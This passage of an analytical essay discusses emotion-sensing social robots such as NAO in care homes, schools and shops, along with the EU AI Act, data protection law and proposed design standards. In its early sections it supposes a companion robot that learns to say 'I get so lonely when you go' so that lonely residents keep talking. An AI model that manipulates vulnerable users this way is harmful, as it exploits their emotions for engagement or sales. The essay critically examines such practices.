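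One difference between a robot and a nurse is scale. A nurse's tact, or her talent for getting her own way, affects one ward, while a software update can change how thousands of robots respond to a sad face. A company can also compare different wordings across all of them to find the one that works best. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that the long-term effects of deception by robots deserve more attention, because it could weaken the trust on which human cooperation depends. If residents learn that a kind voice may be a sales technique, they might become warier of kind people as well. That is a prediction, though, and scale doesn't make a harmless act harmful. Slowing down for confused people is still helpful when robots do it for ten thousand of them. Scale can even make abuse easier to find, since an inspector can read a robot's prompt but has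 no such record of a nurse's intentions.

Another reason is commercial motive, especially if the company earns more when Arthur stays lonely. Earning money from warmth cannot be the whole problem, since the nurse is paid too and hairdressers chat partly for tips. Ifländer and colleagues cite a European survey in which 35 per cent of respondents felt lonely at least some of the time, and warn that companies could exploit this need. A company that charges by the minute has a reason to prolong every conversation with Arthur, while one that charges a flat monthly fee has little reason to do so. "Stay a little longer" sounds the same under either contract, so anyone trying to decide whether the robot is manipulating Arthur might learn more from the contract than from a recording.

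The last reason is that only one side is vulnerable. Arthur can see when the nurse is tired, and he can hurt her feelings. She may feel ashamed if she pushes him too far. In Ifländer and colleagues' account, a person brings real emotional needs to an AI system that has nothing at stake, so any harm from the relationship falls on the person. They add that someone used to such undemanding company may find that other people take more effort. Because the NAO will never need Arthur to listen to its troubles, he could get out of practice at listening to Daniel's.

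A relationship can be lopsided and still do good. A therapist learns far more about a client than the client learns in return, and that is part of why therapy works. But therapists have professional duties, and their clients have someone to complain to. A robot can't take on such duties, so the company or the care home would have to. The law may or may not already require this.

Edith is the hardest case. Some evenings she becomes distressed and tries to leave the building to collect children who grew up decades ago. Carers often distract her, because explaining only upsets her again. A robot that noticed her distress and played her favourite song would be influencing her covertly, through a weakness, and without giving her a reason to stay. By every account above, this would be manipulation, though it might still be the kindest thing to do. The comparison with a parent and a toddler only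 partly supports this, because Edith had decades to form views about how she wanted to be treated. Her daughter may know whether Edith would have wanted the song or preferred someone to sit down and ask about the children.

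## What does the law allow?

A care home that calms Edith with a song is probably not breaking the European Union's AI Act, even if philosophers would call the song manipulation. Under the Act, which entered into force in August 2024, legality depends on what data the robot used to infer her distress, whether she was at work or in education, and how much harm followed. The Act bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires openness about some others and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. Several of these rules can apply to one robot, and which ones apply can change when it moves to a different building.

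### Smiling and being happy

*Article 3* of the Artificial Intelligence Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data here means personal data, such as facial images, produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Software that infers a person's emotions from their frown meets the definition even if it doesn't identify them.

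The definition doesn't cover software that only detects an obvious expression. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), it is emotion recognition to conclude that a person is happy, but not to observe that the person is smiling. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but it would be inferring emotions if it used that count to decide which of them were unhappy. According to the guidelines, which don't bind the courts, a company also can't escape the rules by calling its output an "attitude" instead of an emotion.

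The distinction between a visible cue and an emotion inference is easy to apply to some of NAO's software. A program that outputs "sad 0.41" infers emotion, so it is regulated. The mood module's "negative" output is almost certainly regulated too, because it is meant to describe how the person feels.

A harder case is a program that detects lowered eyebrows and makes the robot ask "What's wrong?" without storing an emotion label. The exemption for detecting an expression ends when someone uses the expression to infer an emotion, and the question makes sense only if the developer has assumed that a frown means distress. A developer could still say that the program only detects a frown, but a court would have good reason to look at what the robot does with the frown as well as at how the code labels it.

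Physical states such as pain and tiredness are also outside the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that this distinction is thin, because software can mistake expressions of pain and fatigue for emotions. It adds that the guidelines don't distinguish mood from emotion. If Arthur winces because his hip hurts, a "pain detector" and a "sadness detector" might analyse the same muscle movement, but only the second would be an emotion recognition system. The classification therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

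### Why words are treated differently

The definition requires biometric data, so it does not cover inferring emotion from written text. The European Commission says this in its guidelines on the bans, although it counts inference from the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric. By the same reasoning, the definition should also exclude a robot that transcribes speech and analyses only the words, though the guidelines' example concerns written articles and no court has settled the point for robots. The definition would cover a robot that also analysed the tremor in Ruth's voice.

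The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) does not treat AI companions that work through language as high-risk in themselves, but says they may become so if they infer emotions from biometric data in voice or video calls.

Oddly, the law puts tighter limits on facial software than on analysis of people's words, even though the word analysis matched people's own reports far more often in the Sanbot conversations. The NAO that interviewed university students about sleep and coffee inferred their emotions only from their answers, so the ban on emotion recognition in education would probably not cover it. A university that fitted the same robot with software that reads emotions from faces would break the ban, unless a medical or safety exception applied.

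One of the Act's stated reasons for restricting emotion recognition is that it is unreliable, but this does little to justify a rule that exempts the better method. A stronger reason for the rule is that people have more control over their words than over their faces. Arthur can decide not to mention his brother, but he may not be able to keep his face still, and a robot that analyses only words learns nothing from a visitor who stays silent. But people also reveal things in conversation without meaning to, and the Americans Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed were only slightly less comfortable with analysis of their faces than of their speech or writing.

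The rule may still have a useful side effect. If a company drops the camera to avoid the rule, its robot can no longer detect Ruth's frown and approach her before she has said anything. But the company can still sell schools a robot that infers which pupils are frustrated from what they say, with fewer legal duties than for one that uses a camera.

### Work and school

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban exists because employees and students are in a weak position to object. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

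The European Commission interprets "workplace" and "education" broadly. Workplaces include shops, cars and temporary sites, and the ban protects trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education ranges from schools to vocational and continuing training, in person or online. But the ban protects the people who work or study there, not everyone who enters. It stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger by voice, but not its customers' anger.

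There are small exceptions for training. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect anyone's promotion, and a drama school may use it in role play if the results can't affect marks. A carer could therefore rehearse a difficult conversation with a NAO robot that comments on her expression, as long as her manager never sees the comments.

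The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. General wellbeing doesn't qualify, and neither does a system for detecting burnout or depression at work or in school. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. An employer might be allowed to measure stress in someone operating dangerous machinery, but could not then use the results to judge that person's performance.

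The law is less clear for autistic pupils. The guidelines give help for autistic students as an example of a permitted medical use, so a school might be allowed to use a system like the one from Turin, but only if it is a certified medical device and its use is strictly necessary, with no less intrusive alternative. A school that bought an ordinary NAO and called its lessons "therapy" would take a considerable risk.

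### What applies in December 2026

In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late. It left the ban on emotion recognition and the duty to inform people as they were.

| Rule | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on emotion inference at work and in education, and on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
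| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI safety components in certain products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban counts as high-risk. From December 2027, makers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The accuracy figure could help buyers a great deal, but only if they know whether it measures agreement with labelled photographs or with people's own accounts of what they felt.

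Many robots may never have to meet these duties. A system already on the market or in use before December 2027 will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A care home could therefore keep using an older NAO for years, whereas a new model launched in 2028 would have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. These might include robots built for care homes run by local councils.

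The duty to inform people is already in force. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. The notice can be a sign, an icon, speech or a combination, but it must be clear and accessible to people with disabilities. One example is a notice at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age.

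The AI Act requires the home only to say that the system is operating. The home doesn't have to explain why or ask permission. A spoken notice from the NAO would come too late for Ruth if the robot had analysed her face before turning to her. Daniel would see a sign at the door, but Ruth might need someone to read it to her while her glasses are upstairs.

The manufacturer has a separate duty to design the robot so that people know they are interacting with AI. The guidelines list humanoid robots and robotic pets among the systems covered. The duty doesn't apply where this is obvious, and visible mechanical parts help to make it so, but a manufacturer can't rely on this exception if children, older people or people with cognitive disabilities are likely users. Even a small plastic humanoid like NAO may therefore have to announce that it is an AI system. The announcement can be useful because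 a resident can see that NAO is a machine without knowing whether a person is choosing its words, as a hidden operator did in the study with the robot Navel.

One announcement is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where users are vulnerable, may be in distress or could become attached to the system. All three could be true of Edith. Calling the robot an "assistant" is too vague, and a warning tone is not enough by itself.

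### How much manipulation is illegal?

The AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The first is the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second is the exploitation of vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Each ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of seriously distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

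This partly resembles the philosophical accounts of manipulation. The influence doesn't have to be hidden or intended. The first ban can apply to people who know about a technique but can't resist it, and the European Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because they improve its performance. The robot that learned to say "I get so lonely when you go" could meet this part of the test.

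It would probably fail on harm. The guidelines' example of a companion is an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to harms such as suicidal behaviour. Keeping Arthur talking for another ten minutes or selling him one month of extra stories is far less serious. The case would be stronger if he spent his savings or stopped seeing Daniel. Regulators should consider how long the harm lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person is, so they might treat the same loss as significant for Edith but not for a healthy adult of 40.

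The second ban does not list loneliness or grief. A company that targeted Arthur because his brother had just died would fall under it only if it was also exploiting a weakness due to his age, a disability or his social or economic situation. A lawyer might argue that living alone at 80 is such a situation, but that argument would be harder to make for a grieving 40-year-old. The ban therefore leaves a gap for passing emotional states, and detecting those is what makes emotion sensing most useful to a seller.

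Consumer law fills part of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer into a buying decision they would not otherwise make. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered significant harm. If the NAO detected Ruth's confusion and simplified a subscription offer by leaving out the renewal charge, the omission would be a strong case under this directive but a weak one under the AI Act. The directive is less help when the robot sells nothing but makes someone dependent on its companionship.

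### One NAO in four places

Suppose the same NAO robot, with facial analysis switched on, spends a week in each of four places. The table covers only the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition.

| Place | Whose emotions may it infer from faces? | Whose may it not? | Who must tell people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | Nobody's, apart from narrow medical or safety uses | Pupils and teachers | The school, if an exception applies |
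| Care home | Residents and visitors | Carers, other staff and volunteers | The home |
| Shop | Customers | Staff | The shop |
| Family home | Family and guests | Usually no limit under the ban | Nobody, if the use is purely personal |

A school can't make emotion sensing in the classroom legal by asking for consent, because the ban has no exception for consent. It can still teach with the robot if facial analysis is turned off. A child may practise French with an emotion-sensing app outside school, but the European Commission considers the app banned if the school requires pupils to use it.

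A university team testing a new system may have more freedom, because the Act doesn't apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A school can't claim this exemption by calling ordinary lessons a trial, and a commercial product doesn't qualify just because a researcher uses it.

The care home is a difficult case because residents and staff share the room. When a carer bends down to talk to Ruth, the camera may capture both faces, but the law allows the robot to analyse only Ruth's. In the guidelines, a supermarket that watches for suspicious customers must make sure that it isn't also tracking employees, and a care home should expect the same requirement. The robot could analyse only people wearing a badge, provided that enrolled residents wear one and staff never do. A home that can't separate the two groups would be safer leaving the feature off.

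The home also can't solve the staff problem by saying that the robot monitors staff wellbeing. It doesn't need a medical reason to use the robot to sense residents' emotions, because residents are neither working nor studying. Their main protection under the Act is the notice, at least until the high-risk duties take effect.

The shop has the most freedom to exploit what its robot learns. The robot is allowed to infer that a customer is bored or excited and change its sales pitch, as long as the shop gives notice and the robot stays within the bans on manipulation. The guidelines say the workplace ban doesn't cover emotion-based advertising to customers, including "intelligent billboards". A customer who dislikes the notice at the door can go elsewhere, which Ruth can't do in her own lounge. The law on emotion recognition still treats the two very similarly, which is strange.

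The Act places no duties on people who use the robot for purely personal purposes, so Ruth's son could put a NAO in her old flat without telling her friends that it reads faces. The manufacturer would still have duties, and the May 2026 draft on high-risk systems classifies a smartwatch that monitors its owner's mood as high-risk even if only the owner sees the results. If a care agency supplied the robot and decided how to use it, the agency would have to tell Ruth and her visitors that it reads faces. The agency would also have to keep the robot from reading its carers' faces, because the flat is their workplace.

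### Data protection and consent

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may prohibit a practice that the AI Act does not ban. The GDPR covers some of what the AI Act's definition leaves out because it applies to information about an identifiable person, including both a sentence Ruth says to the robot and a picture of her frown.

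An organisation needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to use such data. Consent must be free, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The pressures on residents and staff described earlier could therefore make their consent legally invalid. A home might instead claim a "legitimate interest" in the residents' welfare, but it would have to show that reading their faces was necessary and that the residents' own interests didn't outweigh the home's. Necessity would be hard to show, since a carer can ask Ruth how she is. Even if the home met both conditions, residents could object to the use of their data.

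The GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify a person, but not to data about emotions as such. The AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require that they be used for identification. Under the GDPR, scoring an unknown visitor's frown may therefore get less protection than using face recognition to check that he hasn't enrolled, even though the check is meant to protect him. A record that Arthur has had "low mood all week" could well count as health data, because it suggests depression. The home would then need a further justification, such as his explicit consent or the provision of care.

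People also have the right to see their data and have errors corrected. If the robot wrote "sad" in Ruth's notes at 3 p.m., she can ask the home to correct it. The home might reply that the record is accurate, because the software did produce that label.

In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints under the GDPR for using software that analysed recorded customer calls for signs of emotion and helped decide whom to ring back. The bank had not properly told customers about the analysis or given them a real chance to object. A shop whose robot analysed emotion in customers' voices would face the same questions about informing them and letting them object.

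Britain is outside the AI Act but has kept its own version of the GDPR. In October 2022 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against "immature" emotion analysis technologies and said it had not yet seen any that met data protection requirements. The warning was about existing law and did not create a ban.

### The United States and China

The United States has separate laws for different parts of the problem, often state by state. Illinois has one of the strictest privacy laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue if the company doesn't. A company whose robot scans faces in a lounge would therefore need a release from each person before scanning them, and a sign on the door would not be enough.

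It is less clear whether the Illinois law covers software that reads an expression but can't identify the person. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law doesn't protect face data that can't identify anyone. On that reading, a company needs Ruth's written release if its robot recognises her by her face, but may not need one if the robot only scores an unidentified person's frown and discards the picture. If the company keeps the video, it would have a weaker argument that it doesn't need a release.

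Illinois also passed a law on AI in therapy in August 2025. It bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, or hold therapeutic conversations with them. The law isn't limited to biometric data, so it also covers emotions detected from words. A therapist there could not use a NAO robot to infer from a client's words that he was sad, but a care home offering ordinary conversation is not a therapist. A company that advertised the robot as a treatment for depression would risk enforcement under the law.

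New York's law on AI companions, which has applied since November 2025, defines them as systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A NAO that turned to Ruth and asked what was wrong would be asking such a question, and a language model with a memory could provide the other two features. The operator must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, and must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, adds protections for children and lets injured users sue.

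These state laws require a companion to detect some emotions, at least when users put them into words, whereas Illinois forbids a therapist's software to do so. The aims are compatible, because the first laws are meant to stop a machine from ignoring someone who says he wants to die, and the Illinois law is meant to stop it from replacing a professional's judgement. But a robot that talks about feelings and is used in several states would need different settings in each.

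China's regulator went further towards requiring emotion sensing in draft rules published for comment in December 2025. The rules covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, a description that would fit many companion robots. They would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. The draft also included provisions against emotional manipulation and proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Such drafts can change before adoption, and companies selling robots in China have to follow the final text.

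The draft and the AI Act both respond to similar fears of dependence, but they treat sensing differently. To detect that Arthur has become too attached, a robot has to keep some record of how he behaves with it. That record could protect him, but a company could also use it to work out when he is least able to refuse an offer. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, already treats biometric data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent for using them, so a duty to look after users would not automatically let companies use their facial data freely.

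### Toys

A toy like the dinosaur in the British focus groups would face several sets of rules in the EU. If it inferred a child's emotions from facial expressions or tone of voice, it would be a high-risk emotion recognition system from December 2027, even for home use. If it used only the child's words, it would probably escape that category. The separate high-risk rules for AI in products cover only parts with a safety function. The European Parliament and Council made clear in 2026 that features meant purely for assistance or convenience don't have one, so the toy's response to a child's frown is unlikely to be covered.

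The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation entered into force in January 2026 but applies only from August 2030. It will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health, including those from digital features. This suits emotion-sensing toys better than older safety rules, which mainly covered choking, chemicals and fire. It will also require evidence that barely exists yet, because the studies of children and NAO described earlier measured reactions over minutes and did not track the children's development over years.

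In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services for children to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Photographs, videos and voice recordings of the child count as personal information, so a connected toy that sends them to a company generally needs that consent whether or not it infers emotions. A toy that analyzed everything on the device and sent nothing would raise fewer problems under this law, but it could still use a child's sadness to promote another toy.

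Authorities can sometimes act without any law on emotion. In 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a wireless microphone, as a concealed surveillance device and told parents to destroy it. The ban was based on the hidden microphone, not on how the doll influenced children, so a toy that openly declared its camera and microphone could pass that test and still be very good at pressuring a child to want the next toy.

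## Which design rules have been proposed, and do they work?

A robot can comply with every applicable law and still ask Ruth, in front of a full lounge, what is wrong. Roboticists, philosophers and standards bodies have proposed stricter rules for designers. Some proposals would eliminate facial expression recognition, and others would let people overrule a robot's conclusions about them. The proposals rest mostly on argument, and few include results from tests with users.

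### Four approaches to reading faces

Bryant and Howard (2024), in *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions*, set out four approaches. A designer can leave facial expression recognition out, let the robot register visible cues without inferring emotions, require explicit consent, or limit the technology to suitable contexts. Bryant and Howard rate each approach on four risks and on how hard it is to implement.

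| | No recognition | Visible cues only | Explicit consent | Limited by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of privacy | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Algorithmic bias | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Data misuse | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Consent mismanagement | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Difficulty | Low | Medium | High | High |

Bryant and Howard rate no risk as high, although their colour key includes that rating. Their ratings are relative and based on argument, not measurement. They also tend to assume that each approach works as intended. For example, they give explicit consent a low rating for consent mismanagement because consent is "obtained and respected", yet they consider this approach one of the two hardest to implement.

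Leaving the technology out appears to have no drawbacks partly because the matrix covers only the risks of using it. The matrix has no row for failing to notice Arthur's grief, misreading feelings or manipulating people.

Under the no-recognition approach, the NAO in the lounge could still find a face and turn towards whoever spoke to it, but its expression analysis would be off by default. Ruth could finish her crossword, and Arthur would get a "good morning" whatever his expression. Bryant and Howard warn that such a robot might seem to lack social skills and be less effective as a result. The loss may be smaller than they suggest, because the facial software did poorly in the Sanbot conversations. A bigger weakness is that the rule covers only faces, so a robot that runs a language model can still infer sadness from what Arthur says. A home that wants no emotion inference needs a broader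 rule.

### Can a robot register a frown and infer nothing?

Under the visible-cue approach, the NAO is allowed to register that Ruth is frowning but not to conclude that she is sad. Bryant and Howard call this a viable middle ground because people display smiles and frowns publicly, but it has more medium ratings than any other approach in their matrix.

Bucci, Marino and Beschastnikh (2023), in *Affective Robots Need Therapy*, defend a similar limit with the example of a dog. A wagging tail can mean that the dog is happy or nervous, and the dog can't say which, so an engineer would do better to build a tail-wagging detector than a happiness detector. They suspect that detecting human happiness is a similar problem. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, likewise writes that inferring anger from a frown alone is closer to a guess than to a science.

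The problem arises when the robot responds to the frown. Suppose the NAO speaks gently whenever it detects one. Its software has no "sad" label and logs only "frown", but the gentle voice makes sense only if the developer assumed that a frown means distress. The design of the robot that asks "What's wrong?" when it detects lowered eyebrows depends on a similar assumption. If someone changed "frown" to "sad" throughout the code, Ruth would still hear the same hushed voice over her crossword. The "frown" label would also make it harder for her to object, because the manufacturer could tell her that the robot doesn't infer emotions.

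A developer might reply that the rule came from trial and error, and that perhaps people who frown prefer a softer voice and nobody needs to know why. That would be a real defence if the developer had data showing the preference. Even then, the preference might exist only because some of the people frowning were upset, and the robot would still be treating Ruth as if she were upset too.

A practical check is to ask designers to justify each of the robot's responses without mentioning a feeling. A robot photographer that waits for everyone to smile passes, because the picture is meant to show people smiling. A robot that offers more light when someone squints at a page also passes, because it is making an inference about eyesight, which the person can easily confirm or deny. The gentle voice fails because designers can't justify it without mentioning a feeling. Applied this strictly, the approach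 permits much less than Bryant and Howard hope for in customer service and education, where a smile or a frown matters mainly as a sign of what the customer or pupil feels.

Renaming the output isn't enough either, because many networks have learned from faces sorted by emotion, and a score labelled "frown" may be the old "sad" score under a new name. Bryant and Howard suggest training software on facial cues without the usual emotion categories. The Facial Action Coding System, which Prégent explains breaks expressions down into individual muscle movements, could supply the vocabulary. This would make the description of Ruth's face more honest, but it would not justify the gentle voice.

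The rule is more useful for records than for behaviour, since a carer can check an entry such as "frowned from 3.00 to 3.10". But a month of such entries would let a manager draw the conclusion that the robot had avoided. Bryant and Howard rate data misuse as medium because cues can stand in for emotion, mood or personality. They report no user test, so it is unclear whether residents would find a frown detector any less intrusive than a sadness detector.

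### Consent and context

Under the consent approach, the NAO would not analyse Ruth's expressions until she opted in. Bryant and Howard give the example of someone who allows the analysis during an assistive therapy session and refuses it elsewhere. Ruth could likewise allow it only during Thursday's exercise class. The robot would also have to check regularly that she still agreed. Bryant and Howard rate bias as medium because software that misreads some groups more than others will do so with or without permission.

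In the lounge, this approach fails for Daniel, whom nobody has asked, and for Edith, who may not understand the question. Even Ruth's agreement means less if the robot's manner misleads or pressures her, so Berzuk and colleagues ask for congruence and autonomy. The closest user test is the video study of a robot wellbeing coach, but the robot asked permission to share an inference, not to make one.

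Limiting the technology by context would spare residents the repeated requests. Psychologists, lawyers and ethicists would help write guidelines in advance, and the robot would follow them in turning its expression analysis on and off. It might analyse faces during a music session but not at meals, during a doctor's visit or while guests were present. Bryant and Howard rate privacy and consent mismanagement as medium, because some settings are more sensitive than others and people may not have agreed explicitly. They rate bias as low, arguing that designers can tailor safeguards to a particular population. The Sanbot study can't show whether context limits would work in a care home, because it excluded people with cognitive impairments.

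The robot also has to recognise the context. To know that Daniel is visiting, it would have to watch the door and tell visitors from residents, which means more sensing. Staff could use a timetable instead, but it would fail if Daniel came on an unscheduled day. Bryant and Howard themselves describe robots that apply such guidelines automatically as more of an aspiration than a reality, and say that extending them beyond controlled settings may be impossible.

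A home could combine the approaches by keeping expression analysis off by default, turning it on only for residents who had opted in, restricting it to scheduled activities and logging only visible cues. This would probably reduce the risks more than any one approach, but the robot's facial software would then be of little use. Bryant and Howard report no user tests of the four approaches, alone or combined.

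### Who decides what a feeling means?

These approaches cover whether a robot may read a face, but not what should happen when the person disagrees with the result. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (Kim, 2026) describes a job candidate who received a low score for "enthusiasm" from an automated video interview. She said that she had been nervous and that restraint was a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score. Kim proposes a principle of affective sovereignty, under which people remain the final interpreters of their own emotions.

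Kim tries to build this principle into the quantity that the software is designed to minimise:

risk = prediction error + override cost + manipulation penalty

The override cost penalizes the software for contradicting what people say they feel. The manipulation penalty applies when it influences their emotions by coercion or deception. Before acting, the software checks how uncertain it is, whether the action fits the user's stated preferences, and whether there are signs of coercion. If it is too uncertain or the action goes against those preferences, it should hold back and ask. The user can then confirm, correct or decline the software's reading of their feelings.

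In simulations, the full set of checks reduced the rate at which the system contradicted users' self-reports from 32.4 to 14.1 per cent, and the rate at which it repeated an error after a correction from 36.4 to 13.2 per cent. However, the system left about 70 per cent of decisions to the user. Kim sees this as respectful, but it makes the improvement hard to interpret.

Kim doesn't specify in the summary whether the 14.1 per cent refers to all decisions or only to those the system made itself. Suppose the system leaves 70 of 100 decisions to the user. If the figure refers to all 100, the system contradicted the user in about 14 of the 30 decisions it made itself, a worse rate than before. Leaving 70 decisions to the user at random would have cut the overall figure to about 10 per cent. If the figure refers only to the 30, the system contradicted the user about four times, a clear improvement.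 No real users took part, and Kim describes a study with 48 people as planned but not yet carried out.

A system can also replace someone's account while appearing to agree with it. For example, if Arthur says he is tired, the NAO might reply, "So your loss is wearing you down." Kim discusses this gap in the measure in another essay, *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, which cites a Stanford finding that 36.3 per cent of chatbot responses summarised what the user had said.

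Kim defends the principle on ethical grounds. Inoshita's argument from ambiguous faces would still apply if the software improved, because better software can't settle the meaning of an expression that is itself ambiguous. The argument protects people less when the meaning is clear. Inoshita accepts that a system may have some limited authority when there is almost no ambiguity, whereas Kim would still leave the final say with the person.

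People can be wrong about their feelings, and neither author claims otherwise. Inoshita compares the person's authority to a patient's right to decide about treatment, which doesn't depend on deciding well. It also doesn't stop anyone from helping. If Arthur says he is fine but hasn't eaten his lunch for three days, a carer can check on him because of the lunches, without telling him what he feels. Inoshita leaves open how to assign authority when several people share the relevant context, as Edith's daughter and carers do.

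### Working out the meaning together

Affective sovereignty works best if Ruth already knows what she feels. Bucci and colleagues start from the constructivist view that people build emotions out of experience, and imagine several people meeting a robot snake. Someone who was once bitten by a snake may feel fear, and someone who kept one as a pet may feel excitement, yet sensors might record a similar rise in heart rate for both. Their feelings also change as they watch each other react, and the memory takes on new meanings when they later discuss it.

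On this view, people have to establish what a smile or a word such as "happy" means as they interact, a process called grounding. The paper's advice is mainly for researchers. In one example, a researcher with a sensor reading that might indicate stress asks the participant to place the experience on a chart and describe it with shapes and colours. The two then agree to call it "anxious" for the rest of the study.

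A NAO could do something similar over several weeks. Ruth might tell it that her frown is her "thinking face", and it could use her phrase from then on. The paper reports no test of a robot that does this. The robot also risks steering her, since the skin-sensor experiment showed that a description can change what people say they feel. Affective sovereignty guards against this by letting the robot take part in the conversation while Ruth chooses the words.

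Bucci and colleagues also describe a therapy in which patients spend weeks or months learning with coaches to understand each emotion. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that people can answer precisely when a robot asks how they feel.

### Asking, accepting correction, showing doubt and forgetting

These ideas suggest four changes in how the NAO behaves. It should ask Ruth whether she would like company instead of telling her that she seems sad. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Affective computing user interface (AUI)* summarises an international technical report that lists both direct questions and physiological signals as ways to identify feelings.

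But answering questions takes effort. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of technology that intervenes in people's emotions in care settings in *From Regulation to Support*. They note that such studies frequently report a high burden on users, with demands that become overwhelming over time. They found that most of the technologies were designed to reduce negative feelings and increase positive ones. They argue for supporting people instead of correcting them, because sadness can help someone grieve. If Arthur answers that he misses his brother, the NAO should let him talk instead of starting a cheerful song.

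The robot should also accept correction. When Ruth says, "I'm doing the crossword," it has to decide how much to learn from that. If it learns only that she wasn't sad at 3.10, it will bother her again tomorrow, but if it learns that her frown never means sadness, it will ignore her on the day she gets bad news. Learning something narrower, such as not to interrupt her crosswords, avoids both mistakes. Inoshita wants organisations to make correction a formal procedure. They would have to tell people which emotion the system had attributed to them, how confident it was and how to correct or reject the result.

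Inoshita suggests that when a face is ambiguous, the system should show the range of possible meanings or leave the interpretation to the person. Announcing "sad 41 per cent, angry 33 per cent" aloud in the lounge would be no kinder than saying "You look sad". The figures might be more useful on a carer's screen, but the carer could easily mistake the 41 per cent score for the probability that Ruth is sad. "Frowning, reason unknown" would be clearer. Inoshita's paper is theoretical and doesn't test any of these displays with users.

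Finally, the robot should delete a reading when someone asks it to. The home could avoid losing Ruth's corrections as well by keeping only her instruction about crosswords, which contains nothing about her emotions.

### What the standards ask for

Technical standards could turn such ideas into common practice. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), or IEEE 7014. It gives guidance on systems that imitate aspects of human empathy, from development to decommissioning, and is free to download. *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, an IEEE article about this work, makes it the makers' responsibility to explain how a system selects emotional data, builds a model of someone's feelings and acts on it. They owe this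 explanation to anyone who might be affected, which in the lounge would include Daniel.

In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), the group that wrote the standard worried that guidance too open to interpretation could "lack teeth" or serve as "ethical whitewashing". They also didn't want to prescribe one correct set of ethics, so they combined normative guidance with tools for self-assessment.

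IEEE 7014.1, *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy*, followed in February 2026 and is more specific. It covers general-purpose AI marketed as companions, assistants and similar partners. A NAO that ran a language model and was sold as a companion would probably fit this description, while one with the tutorial's fixed rules would probably fall only under the broader standard.

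Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* says that about 70 experts wrote the standard's 29 recommendations. It says makers should be honest that the system is a machine, avoid tricks that keep people talking, protect vulnerable users and not overstate what the system understands. Describing a negative valence score as detecting "that you are sad", as NAO's tutorial does, would break the recommendation against overstatement. The lab's director of this project also chaired the working group, so the page is not an independent assessment.

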